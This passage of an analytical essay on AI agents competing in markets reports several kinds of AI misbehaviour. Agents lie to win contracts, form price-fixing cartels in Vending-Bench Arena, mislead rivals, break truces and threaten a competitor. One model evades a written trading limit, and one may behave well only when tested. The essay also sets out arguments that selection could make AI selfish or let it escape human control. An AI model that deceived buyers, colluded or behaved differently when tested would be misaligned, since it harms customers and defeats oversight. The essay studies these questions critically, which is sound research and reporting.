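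After one rewrite, the agents won far more contracts, although their abilities had not changed. When the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its statements containing a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%. Qwen3-Max's win rate rose from 8% to 44%, and its share of statements containing a falsehood rose from 52% to 68%.

Ying and colleagues' experiment can't establish their conclusion that competition makes deception evolve. No agent went bankrupt or was copied, and each rewrote its instructions only once. Even before the rewrite, agents without permission to deceive made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions. After it, their win rates rose much more steeply than their rate of lying, so they may have won mainly by becoming more persuasive.

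The evidence on honest strategies is also unclear. When the researchers asked agents to become more honest, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract. The paper treats this as proof that honesty can win if the agent argues hard enough. But the auditor counted more than five false claims per session from Gemini, and fewer than four from agents that received no guidance. By that count, Gemini seems to have been less honest, although a smaller share of its statements contained falsehoods.

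Dishonest strategies transferred better to new work. When agents reused a strategy from one contract on nine others, Qwen won all nine after guidance to deceive, but only 67% of them after guidance to be honest. An agent willing to lie can claim long experience in any bid, while an honest agent has to find something it does well.

The client in this experiment never saw the finished work. In AI-Work, an agent that performed badly would lose its good rating, and a real client would at least notice a missed deadline. Lying should therefore be most profitable in one-off sales and in work whose quality the buyer can't judge even after delivery.

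### Surviving with help from other agents

An agent that is short of money might also survive if another agent gives it some. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) created small worlds of six agents, each with 38 units of energy. Each agent lost 3 units a day, plus 0.08 each time it used its model, and it stopped for good if it ran out. Three cybersecurity puzzles appeared each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units to the agent that solved them. The agents could talk, vote, give each other energy and compete for the puzzles, but their instructions didn't tell them how to treat each other.

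The main comparison covered 12 worlds of up to 25 days, and the agents lasted an average of 11 days. In total, they earned 944 units of energy, about a quarter of the roughly 3,800 they spent. They ran mostly on their starting energy, just as new capital kept the arithmetic sellers going.

Transfers from other agents kept some agents running longer. Of the 86 transfers, 34 went to an agent that couldn't pay the next day's charge. Of those, 32 were large enough to cover it, and 30 of the recipients were still running after the charge. Some transfers were loans that the recipient repaid within a day.

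The agents elected a leader in all 12 worlds. In half of them, the leader decided who received the puzzles, while in the others the leader had only a title and the system assigned the puzzles at random. Leaders who could assign puzzles gave themselves more work, and work and energy were shared less equally among the agents. But fewer puzzles went unassigned, and the longest time any agent went without work was shorter. In one case, an agent promised another a puzzle in return for its vote, won the election and gave the work to others. It later admitted breaking the promise.

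Zhang and Shang then changed parts of this world. Removing the instruction to survive made little difference. When running out of energy no longer stopped agents, transfers fell from 41 to 1, but the agents still competed for office and work. Each test used only four worlds, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

An agent in such a world can outlast a better worker because it has generous neighbours or controls the jobs. The experiment doesn't show whether these habits would spread, because nobody replaced the agents that stopped. Of the four designs below, only the arithmetic market combines failure with inheritance.

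| Study | How an agent fails | How behaviour changes | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Goes bankrupt and leaves the market | Altered copies of profitable agents replace it | Accuracy or brevity, depending on the costs |
| Chiu and colleagues | Wins fewer jobs | Agents respond to earlier rounds | Low bids and planning ahead |
| Ying and colleagues | Loses a contract | Each agent rewrites its instructions once | Persuasion, with more false claims |
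| Zhang and Shang | Runs out of energy | Agents respond to each other | Access to work and gifts from others |

### Whether selection makes agents selfish

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition will probably make the most influential AI agents selfish, meaning that they will behave in ways that spread their own designs at the expense of others, whatever they intend. For example, when a male lion kills another male's cubs, their mother is ready to mate sooner, so the killer has more offspring and the behaviour spreads without any malice on his part.

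Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. To show that this doesn't require genes, Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers, whose makers competed for users and copied each other's features until even Microsoft built its browser on the technology behind Google's. AI agents also vary, developers base new ones on old ones, and the more useful agents gain more users.

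Hendrycks argues that selection usually favours selfishness. Animals help relatives and partners who can return the favour, but he doubts that these conditions will hold between people and much more capable AI systems. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The rival's agent has more options and will sometimes make more money. Companies also have a reason to remove human checks that slow their agents down. Even if most developers built considerate agents, less considerate ones could take over the market. This could happen quickly, because a new generation of AI might take minutes instead of years, and at that pace the 41 rounds in the candle example would take an afternoon.

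In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but think the conditions are too weak to support this conclusion. They place evolutionary processes on a scale from more to less Darwinian. In the most Darwinian cases, variation is small and unplanned, and offspring inherit their traits from a few parents. AI engineers, by contrast, make large changes on purpose and take ideas from many sources. People also decide which systems to keep, and can choose helpful and obedient ones.

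Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to the domestication of animals. Intense selection made dogs friendlier to people because breeders didn't let aggressive dogs reproduce. Competition between AI companies could similarly favour harmless agents if customers want them. An essay on the website Human Progress defines domestication as human control over reproduction, which makes house cats only partly domesticated. The traits domestication produces depend on what the breeder wants, and the essay notes that some breeders have selected dogs for aggression towards other animals.

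Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* counts the selection of system prompts as domestication when people set the criteria and control the copying. Pilgrim and colleagues did both, so their arithmetic sellers were domesticated by this definition. Yet in one of their markets, this selection produced agents that were wrong nine times in ten. The experimenters chose parents only by profit, and low accuracy came with low costs. Controlling which agents get copied therefore protects people only from the traits they check for.

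The comparison with dogs is weak here, because a breeder soon finds out when a dog bites, but an owner who reads only the monthly accounts may not find out that an agent has been ignoring refund requests. Hendrycks's prediction goes much further, to agents that resist removal and try to gain power. The arithmetic sellers did neither, and none of the other experiments tested whether selection would lead agents to do so.

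Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which highly capable AI systems escape human control and reproduce on their own, as domestic animals do when they go feral. Selection could then favour the systems best at staying alive and eliminating competitors. Agents built on Automaton can already start copies of themselves, but they have yet to show that they can cover their own costs. An ownerless business would be closer to the feral case than Luna's shop is, because nobody could replace its agent. Salib and Goldstein's proposed limit on copying would let humans keep some control.

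Owners can prevent the feral case by choosing which agents to copy, but their interests differ from their customers'. The candle shop's founder would quickly replace an agent that lost money, but has much less reason to replace one that overcharges customers.

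## Prices when the sellers are algorithms

A shop can overcharge only as long as its rivals don't undercut it. Suppose two shops sell the same candle for $20, and each spends $12 to buy and ship one. If one shop drops its price to $19, it takes most of the customers, and the other has to follow or lose them. In the standard model of this rivalry, called Bertrand competition, the goods are identical and buyers always choose the cheapest. As *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* explains, the price then falls to the cost of supplying one more unit, which is $12 in this example.

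But the two shops compete every day. Each may learn that if it cuts its price, the other will too, and both may then stay at $20. This is tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement. Sellers who agree on a price form a cartel, which is illegal in most countries.

An agent that must earn money to keep running has a reason to cut prices, because it needs sales today, and a reason to keep them up, because it needs a profit on each sale.

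### Rival vending machines

In Vending-Bench Arena, Andon Labs puts several simulated vending machines at one location and gives each to a different AI agent. The agents find suppliers, haggle, set prices and answer customers for a simulated year, and each agent's score is its final bank balance. They can also email each other, trade stock and send money. In the July 2026 round, the agents knew their rivals were AI agents but saw only human pseudonyms for them, according to TechFeed. Customers almost always buy the cheapest option, so the price should fall close to cost.

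Some agents formed cartels. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 recruited its three rivals, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, into an agreement to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water, according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 4.6 also directed competitors to expensive suppliers while hiding its own good suppliers. When GPT-5.2 ran out of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it goods at markups of 22% to 75%.

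The next models differed in whether they started or joined collusion. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.8 accepted an offer to coordinate and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five later runs in which Claude Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 started any price collusion. Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations, and GPT-5.5 never did. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal, then later considered presenting it as "market stabilization".

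Collusion didn't make Fable 5 the winner. It finished behind both rivals in the Arena, including the one that refused to collude.

Agents also broke their agreements. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that no agent sell drinks for less than $2.15, when all of them were paying $1.50 a drink. The others agreed, and Sol then cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). Suppose 90 customers a day each buy one drink from one of three machines. If all three charge $2.15, each sells 30 drinks and makes a profit of $19.50. If only Sol charges $2.14, it can sell all 90 and make $57.60 a day until the others respond.

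Sol won that round with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while Sol won despite paying $655.

The rules of the simulation probably encouraged much of this. The agents were instructed to do "whatever it takes" to maximise their balance. They could report unfair behaviour to the management, but every report got the same automatic reply and led to no action. The simulation also ends after a year, which gives agents a reason to cheat near the end, when rivals have little time to retaliate.

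Some models also recognised that they were in a simulation. Petersson (2026), a co-founder of Andon Labs, says in *Vending-Bench* that this makes it hard to tell how they would treat real customers. He also stresses that nobody told the agents to collude. The results are good evidence that current models can organise a cartel when doing so looks profitable, but weak evidence of how often an agent would do so in a shop whose owner could be fined.

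### Learning high prices without an agreement

The Arena cartels depended on email. Algorithms can also reach high prices when they can't communicate at all.

Economists began writing about algorithmic collusion around 2015, and *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) credits a simulation by Emilio Calvano and colleagues with making it a heated topic. In that simulation, published in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), two algorithms repeatedly set prices for similar products. Each could choose from 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous period. The researchers gave neither algorithm any information about how demand worked or whether it had a rival.

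Both used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The algorithm keeps a table with a row for each pair of prices it might have seen last period and a column for each price it could charge now. That makes 225 rows and 15 columns. Each cell contains an estimate of the profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After each period the algorithm updates the cell it has just used:

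new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this period + δ × best estimate in the next row)

Here α determines how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ, set to 0.95, is the weight on the future. The algorithm mostly picks prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the price with the highest estimate.

The researchers measured profit gain on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the profit of a monopoly that owned both products. In their main example, each unit costs 1 to supply. Each seller earns 0.223 a period at the competitive price of about 1.47 and 0.337 at the monopoly price of about 1.92. The algorithms ended with a profit gain of about 85%, or a profit of roughly 0.32 a period for each seller. The gain was still 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

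To find out why the prices stayed high, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response. Both then raised their prices gradually, returning to near the old level within about seven periods. This punishment nearly always made the initial cut unprofitable.

The algorithms learn in stages to punish price cuts. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) explains that neither can learn to collude while both choose prices at random, because random prices don't punish a cut. As they experiment with random prices less often, each faces a rival that behaves more predictably. An algorithm that cuts a high price earns more for one period, but then its rival cuts too and its profits fall. These low profits reduce the algorithm's estimate of what it will earn by cutting. Eventually that estimate falls below its estimate for keeping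 the price high, and it stops cutting.

### Slow learners and identical rivals

The algorithms took about a million periods to reach that point. A shop that changed its prices every hour would need about 114 years, and one that changed them every minute would need almost two years. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* finds that more advanced algorithms can learn to collude much faster in the same market, though they did so only in some runs.

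High prices can also result from bad learning. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) calls collusion genuine if rewards and punishments sustain it, and spurious if the algorithms have failed to discover that undercutting would be profitable. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued in 2023 that seemingly collusive results came from too little experimentation. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, cites work in which Q-learning algorithms that experimented enough showed no collusion. The punishment test suggests that the collusion in Calvano and colleagues' market was genuine. The difference hardly matters to customers while the collusion lasts, but a single new seller could end the spurious kind by trying a lower price.

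Whether algorithms collude also depends on when they learn. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds plenty of collusion when two simple algorithms learn at the same moments and hardly any when they don't. In its simulation, switching from synchronised to unsynchronised updates stopped the algorithms from settling on high prices together. But these algorithms had no memory of earlier prices, so they couldn't punish a price cut. In a 2021 study by Timo Klein, algorithms that took turns and could react to the rival's current price did learn to collude.

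In most of these simulations, the two sellers are copies of each other that have trained together. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites experiments in which collusion broke down when algorithms met opponents they hadn't trained with. But it also finds that differences in pricing technology can increase collusion. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay found that differences in repricing speed can keep both sellers' prices high even without collusion. If one online shop reprices every hour and another once a week, the slower one gains little by cutting its price, because the faster one can undercut it within the hour.

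There is little evidence that many businesses use Q-learning to set prices. The simulations show that algorithms can reach high prices without an agreement, but they are much weaker evidence of how often this happens. The objection that the simulations assume identical sellers is weaker for AI-run businesses than for the algorithms of 2020, because thousands of shops could rent the same model.

### Language models and petrol stations

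A language model's training data describes price wars, so the model doesn't need a million periods to discover them. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested this in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, using agents based on GPT-4. In each period, each agent received recent prices and profits, wrote notes for later periods and set a price. The agents reached prices well above the competitive level within 300 periods, which is less than two weeks if prices are set hourly.

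*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) studies collusion that arises without anyone designing the agents to collude. The researchers told the agents only to seek long-run profit. When they added a reminder that undercutting competitors usually increases sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. The agents' notes also showed a concern with avoiding price wars, and tests suggested that this concern helped keep prices up. A shop owner could therefore change prices across a whole market with one sentence in an agent's instructions, without knowing it.

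Agents that differ have more trouble colluding. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) shows that collusion is harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than the other, because the impatient one has more to gain from undercutting. In ten runs that paired language models with Q-learning algorithms, prices never settled. This fits the Arena results, in which GPT-5.5 refused every offer from Fable 5. A refusal like this leaves a cartel with little to gain, because customers can buy from the agent that refused.

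The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues didn't know which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden shifts in how a station set prices, such as more frequent price changes. Stations without local competitors did not increase their margins after adopting the software, which suggests that it wasn't simply better at judging demand. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it. The increase was 28% in the 2020 version of the study and took about a year to appear, which is consistent with the algorithms having to learn. The researchers couldn't inspect the software, so they can't rule out a cause other than learning, such as a shared supplier that designed it to avoid price wars.

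### When the next period may not come

Whether collusion lasts depends on how a seller weighs a large profit now against smaller ones later. Suppose two sellers each earn 50 a period while they collude. If one undercuts the other, it takes the whole market and earns 100 for one period. Its rival then retaliates, and both earn 0 in every later period.

If a seller values each period's profit at v times the previous one, colluding forever is worth

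50 + 50v + 50v² + … = 50 / (1 − v)

Collusion is worth at least 100 to a seller, the amount it gets by undercutting, when v is 0.5 or more. When v is 0.95, collusion is worth 1,000, ten times as much as undercutting.

The risk of failure reduces v. If the same seller has only a 50% chance of surviving each period, next period's profit is worth 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475 of today's. Collusion is then worth about 95, so the seller takes the 100. It would need a survival chance of about 53% a period to keep colluding. One seller at high risk of failure is enough to bring prices down, even if its rival has plenty of money and good reason to keep them high.

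More sellers make collusion more fragile, because each gets a smaller share of the same profit while the gain from undercutting stays at 100.

| Sellers | Profit each while colluding | Lowest v that sustains collusion | Lowest chance of surviving each period, at a patience of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 0.50 | 53% |
| 3 | 33 | 0.67 | 70% |
| 4 | 25 | 0.75 | 79% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 95% |

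Ten thinly funded agents that each have a 90% chance of surviving a period can't sustain high prices, so their customers benefit. But price wars can bankrupt the weakest agents. If three well-funded sellers remain, each with a 99% chance of surviving a period, their v is 0.94 and they can easily sustain collusion. Survival pressure can therefore lower prices for a while and raise them later.

An Arena agent, Opus 4.8, used this difference in staying power when a rival business, Eastport, charged less than the agreed price. It warned Eastport that the two other sellers had "far deeper reserves" and that Eastport "would bleed out first".

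New sellers could undo the effect. Opening an online candle shop is cheap, and copying an agent to run it is cheaper, so selling a $12 candle for $20 should attract competitors. They would be less willing to enter if they expected the surviving sellers to start another price war. Opening a petrol station or a vending site is also much harder than opening an online shop.

The time between price changes also matters a great deal, because an agent has more reason to undercut if it is likely to fail before its rivals can respond. If rivals reprice hourly, an agent with a 50% chance of surviving the month has a 99.9% chance of surviving until the next price change. It has little reason to undercut, because its rivals will match the cut long before it is likely to fail. Survival pressure should therefore break collusion mainly when rivals respond slowly or the agent is only hours from running out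 of money.

An agent that cares about staying in operation, rather than profit itself, may also behave differently. Suppose it has no savings and pays 40 a period for computing. Colluding brings in 50 a period, which covers that cost indefinitely, while undercutting brings in 100 once, which covers it for only two periods, so the agent should keep colluding. But if it also has a debt of 60 due this period, it needs 100 right away to pay for both, and only undercutting will bring that in.

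Human businesses in financial trouble have both cut and raised prices. Meghan Busse found that between 1985 and 1992, American airlines in poor financial condition were more likely to start price wars. Judith Chevalier and David Scharfstein found that supermarkets short of money raised their prices relative to competitors' in recessions. Shoppers don't switch supermarkets at once, so a chain that needed cash could charge its regular customers more and accept losing some of them later. Agents that sell standard goods to buyers who compare prices are closer to the airlines, while the supermarkets are a better guide to agent-run shops whose customers rarely compare prices or have their payment details and delivery history stored there.

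### What competition law forbids

American law treats the Arena cartels differently from the simulated duopoly. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Two companies whose agents settled a minimum price by email would have a hard time arguing that no agreement existed. According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Act, then proposed price floors and a division of products anyway.

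Tacit collusion is generally lawful. The US Supreme Court wrote in 1993 that it is "not in itself unlawful". Under European Union law, too, companies collude illegally only if they agree or otherwise coordinate, and observing each other's prices isn't enough. One practical reason is that a court can order two shops to stop discussing their prices, but it can't sensibly order each to set prices as if it didn't know what the other charged. The two algorithms in the duopoly never communicated, so businesses that used them would probably have broken neither law.

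Existing law can deal with software that carries out an agreement between people to fix prices. In 2015 the US Department of Justice charged David Topkins, who sold posters online, with agreeing with competitors to use algorithms to coordinate their prices, and he pleaded guilty. The harder recent cases concern competitors that never spoke to each other but bought the same pricing software.

In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents. It alleged that landlords gave RealPage private data about their leases, and that the software used this data to advise competing landlords. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' private data when it recommends rents, and to train its software on private data only if the data is at least 12 months old. The company didn't admit wrongdoing.

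Hotel guests in Las Vegas lost a similar case, *Gibson v. Cendyn*, in August 2025. They argued that several hotels had restrained trade by licensing the same pricing software. By the time a federal appeals court ruled, the guests no longer claimed that the software pooled the hotels' confidential information. The court held that independently buying the same software was not enough to restrain trade. Two candle shops that rent the same model seem closer to these hotels than to RealPage's landlords, as long as the developer doesn't pass one shop's private data to the other.

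State laws go somewhat further. Since December 2025, New York has banned landlords from setting rents through software that coordinates them. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing software in every industry if two or more parties use it and it draws on competitors' data. The law forbids using such software as part of a conspiracy or coercing anyone to adopt the software's recommended prices. It also makes it easier for a lawsuit to get past its first stage. A language model that looks up rivals' prices for thousands of shops might fit the definition of shared software. But if each shop's agent raised prices on its own, there would be no conspiracy or coercion, so the law probably wouldn't apply.

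The legal economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should ban certain pricing algorithms, whether or not their owners had agreed on prices. Authorities would test an algorithm by feeding it different rival prices and looking for the pattern of reward and punishment. This would work well for a Q-learning table, which gives the same answer whether or not it is being tested, but a language model may recognise the test. Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 refused to do something unethical, it seemed to do so to avoid consequences, such as a penalty built into the simulation. An agent that refuses for that reason could pass the test and collude afterwards.

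Competition law also has little power over the survivors of a price war. Authorities can block a merger that would leave three sellers, but if a price war drives out seven of ten sellers, they can't keep those seven in business. In the United States, someone who sues over predatory pricing must show that the seller charged less than its own costs and was likely to recover the losses later through higher prices.

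Penalties deter price-fixing because they fall on people. Under the Sherman Act, a court can fine a company up to $100 million and send an individual to prison for up to ten years. The founder of the candle shop therefore has a strong reason to check what the agent writes to competitors. If an ownerless shop fixed prices, a court could take its money, but there might be nobody to send to prison.

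## Trading, lending and runs when AI agents hold the money

An agent that overcharges for candles harms the people who buy them, and one that trades with borrowed money can also harm its lender. If thousands of agents sell the same shares at once, the fall in price hurts people who have never dealt with any of them. How dangerous this is depends on how well the agents trade and how similarly they behave.

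### Six models with $10,000 each

The best-known trial with real money is Alpha Arena, a contest launched on 18 October 2025 by the start-up Nof1. It gave six language models $10,000 each and let them trade for 17 days without human intervention. Nof1 describes the rules in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. The models traded on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange where outsiders can check every trade. Every two or three minutes, each model received recent prices, statistics calculated from them and the state of its account. It could then bet on a rise or a fall, keep its position or close it. The models received no news, and each had the goal of maximising profit.

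They traded perpetual futures, contracts that track the price of a coin and never expire. A trader puts up only part of a contract's value, which magnifies gains and losses. On 19 October, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 put up about $3,350 for a contract on $67,000 of bitcoin. Bitcoin rose by less than 3% overnight, and Claude made about $1,840 before fees, or 55% of its stake. Claude had set an automatic exit. Without it, a fall of less than 4% would have cost Claude about $2,500.

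By the next morning, Claude's account was 23% above its starting value, but two weeks later it had lost at least 31%. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) and ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* give different final results for the four losing models, perhaps because open positions were valued at different times.

| | Return according to Sina | Return from ForkLog's balances |
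|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.9% | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% | −42.0% |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% | −57.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% | −45.6% |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% | −58.7% |
| All six together | −28.0% | −29.5% |

Qwen3-Max traded 43 times and took large positions, while Gemini traded 238 times and paid a fee each time. This behaviour probably reflects the instructions as well as the models. In early tests, fees wiped out the models' many small gains, so Nof1 rewrote the prompt to encourage fewer, larger trades. The models were also sensitive to how the prompt presented data. When it listed prices from newest to oldest, several models read them as oldest to newest, even though a note explained the order.

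Written limits may not be enough to control an agent. In one test, Nof1 barred Gemini 2.5 Flash from choosing to hold more than three times in a row. The model announced a new trading plan, which reset the count, and went back to holding.

Nof1 switched to tokens that track American technology shares for its next round, in November and December 2025. Eight models each traded in four versions of the contest: an ordinary one, a defensive one, one that showed them their rivals' results and one with high leverage. Each of the 32 accounts started with $10,000. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the accounts together lost about a third of the money and that only six made a profit. In an announcement quoted in ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*, Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, said that the winner, Grok 4.20, made money in all four versions, so the other seven models made a profit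 in only two of their 28 accounts. Azhang told Bloomberg, whose article ThinkAdvisor republished, that simply giving a language model money to trade is "not a thing yet". Nof1 has announced a second season with longer reasoning and web search, but according to Sina it had not begun by late November 2026.

### Why 17 days say little about skill

An excellent fund might beat cash by 15% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 15%. Over 17 days, its skill adds about 0.7%, while luck typically moves the result by about 3.2% in either direction. The effect of skill grows in proportion to time, but the effect of luck grows only with the square root of time. After four years, skill has added 60% and luck has typically moved the result by 30%, so an observer can be fairly confident that the fund is good. Leverage doesn't shorten the wait, because it multiplies both effects equally.

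In a contest with several traders, at least one will also usually make money, even if none of them is skilled. If each of six traders has an even chance of making money and their results are independent, at least one will do so 98% of the time. According to ThinkAdvisor, the blog Flat Circle counted 11 AI trading contests. All 11 had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two.

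The losses are better evidence than the ranking, because high fees and excessive trading hurt many models in both rounds. *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* calls the results so far "indistinguishable from random". But public contests may miss the best agents because, as the title suggests, anyone with a profitable agent has a reason to keep quiet.

Researchers can repeat the test in simulation. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested six models in 91 runs on the American stock markets of 2020, 2022 and 2026. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random choices ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, compared with a gap of only 8.7 points between the best and worst models in 2026.

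Wang then subtracted what each agent would have earned by holding the market and a few common types of share. The remainder, known as alpha, might reflect skill, but it was not statistically significant in any run. The agents favoured shares with good news, yet in tests with two of the models they earned as much without the headlines. They even had an unfair advantage in the older periods, because the models had read about those years in training. When asked from memory how shares had moved in 2022, GPT-5.6 Luna got the direction right 75% of the time.

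These were mostly mid-sized models that made decisions once a week, so stronger agents may do better. But the agents followed rules well. When Wang told one to keep 30% of its money in cash in uncertain markets, it cut its shareholdings by about that amount. So if an agent has an owner, the owner can limit its risk fairly well with a one-sentence instruction.

### How traders can profit by holding back

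Two traders with the same good information may both earn more if they trade on it less. Suppose they learn that a share priced at $100 is worth $110, and every thousand shares they buy raises the price by $1. If they compete, each buys about 3,300 shares, the price reaches $106.67, and each makes about $11,100. If each buys only 2,500, the price stops at $105 and each makes $12,500. Either could briefly make more, about $14,100, by buying 3,750 shares while the other still bought 2,500.

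Holding back also makes the price less useful to everyone else. A lender that used the share price to judge the company would undervalue it by $5 instead of $3.33.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji tested whether learning algorithms would discover this. Their simulation extends a 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle. Several informed traders know what an asset is worth. Noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash, and a third group responds only to the price. A market maker sets the price after seeing the orders. The informed traders used Q-learning, the same trial-and-error method as in the pricing simulations, and never communicated. They still learned to earn more than they would have by competing.

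The algorithms reached this result in two ways. They learned to punish each other when there was little noise trading and many investors ignored information. Each traded cautiously as long as the price stayed near the level it expected. If the price moved too far, they all began to trade aggressively, which cut everyone's profits. This works only if an unexpected price is a reliable sign that one of them has stopped trading cautiously, so heavy noise trading prevents it.

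In noisier markets, the algorithms traded cautiously because they learned badly. Aggressive trading produces larger swings in profit. After one day of heavy losses, an algorithm may lower its estimate of the profit from aggressive trading so far that it never trades that way again, so the estimate isn't corrected even if the loss was bad luck. After a day of large gains, it keeps trading aggressively until more typical results bring the estimate back down, and a later loss can still make it stop. Eventually all the algorithms trade cautiously. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". Goldstein told Fortune (2025) that the algorithms don't act aggressively and that "in the long run, it's good for them."

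Less noise makes punishment better at sustaining collusion, but it also makes collusion through bad learning rarer. Both kinds of collusion make prices reflect information less well and make it harder for other investors to trade without moving the price. When punishment sustains the collusion, the profits come mainly from investors who ignore information; when bad learning does, they come mainly from noise traders.

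In a Bloomberg column, *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) objects to calling this collusion and asks, "How can you have secret agreements without agreements?" That is a fair point about the law, which generally allows tacit collusion, but it doesn't make the prices any more accurate.

A more serious doubt is whether the result would survive competition. All the algorithms in the simulation were identical. A trader with a better algorithm could exploit cautious rivals, and hedge funds spend heavily on finding such advantages. Dou and colleagues reply that rivals would then upgrade too, until nobody made much money, so traders may prefer to keep simple algorithms. But each fund would still gain by upgrading first, and they don't explain in this reply what would stop it. The simulation is better evidence of what could happen among a few similar traders than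 of what happens in a large stock market.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Bad learning costs other investors a little on each trade, but a faulty trading program can destroy a firm in a morning. Knight Capital, an American brokerage that handled orders for other firms, had such a fault on 1 August 2012. According to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, its order-routing program contained old code that Knight had stopped using. While trying to fill 212 small customer orders, the program sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Investment Executive reports that Knight had received automated emails about the fault before trading opened but had not acted on them.

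Knight traded 397 million shares and ended up with several billion dollars of positions it didn't want. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The loss took the firm to the edge of bankruptcy and was far larger than the $12 million penalty the American securities regulator later announced for its failure to have adequate safeguards (SEC, 2013).

Knight survived because investors put in $400 million within a week in return for a large stake. An ownerless trading firm could not raise money this way, because it would have no shares to sell and no directors to agree to the sale.

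Knight's program was simple software. A modern agent might have noticed that something was wrong, but it might also have caused the failure itself. The damage stayed mostly within one firm because other traders were running different software and were happy to trade with Knight at prices that suited them. If the other large traders had made the same mistake at the same time, there would have been far fewer buyers for what they were selling.

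### From a fall to a run

Similar behaviour can be dangerous even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose an agent has $100 of its own, borrows $400 and buys $500 of shares. It sensibly limits the value of its shares to five times its own money. When the price falls by 5%, the shares are worth $475. The agent still owes $400, so its own money has shrunk to $75 and it may now hold only $375 of shares. It sells $100 worth and repays part of the loan.

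If one agent does this, the price hardly moves, but if all the large holders follow the same rule, they sell about a fifth of their shares at once. Suppose that pushes the price down another 5%. Each agent's own money falls to $56, and the rule requires it to sell a fifth again. After five such falls, the price is down 23% and each agent has lost three-quarters of its money. If only a tenth of the holders followed the rule, and the price moved in proportion to their sales, the second fall would be about 0.5% and the third too small to notice.

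A bank can fail in a similar way. Suppose it owes $1,000 to each of 1,000 depositors. Its loans will bring in enough to repay them all if it can wait, but only $800,000 if it has to sell them today. If everyone withdrew today, the first 800 depositors would get all their money and the last 200 would get nothing. A depositor who expects the others to withdraw should therefore withdraw too, even though everyone would be repaid if they all waited.

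If a bank's depositors are agents running on one model, they are more likely to all withdraw or all stay, because each can predict the others unusually well. An agent that decides to withdraw can infer that its copies are deciding the same thing, which gives it a reason to withdraw quickly. The same reasoning could also prevent a run, because an agent that decides to stay can infer that its copies will stay too.

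There is evidence that similar strategies can fail together. In August 2007, many American hedge funds that chose shares with statistical models lost heavily over a few days, although the market as a whole moved little. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo concluded that one or more large funds had probably sold their holdings quickly, which lowered the prices of shares that other funds also held and made those funds sell too. Software that follows fixed rules can have the same effect without AI. On 10 October 2025, a week before Alpha Arena began, President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, and cryptocurrency exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of leveraged positions within a day.

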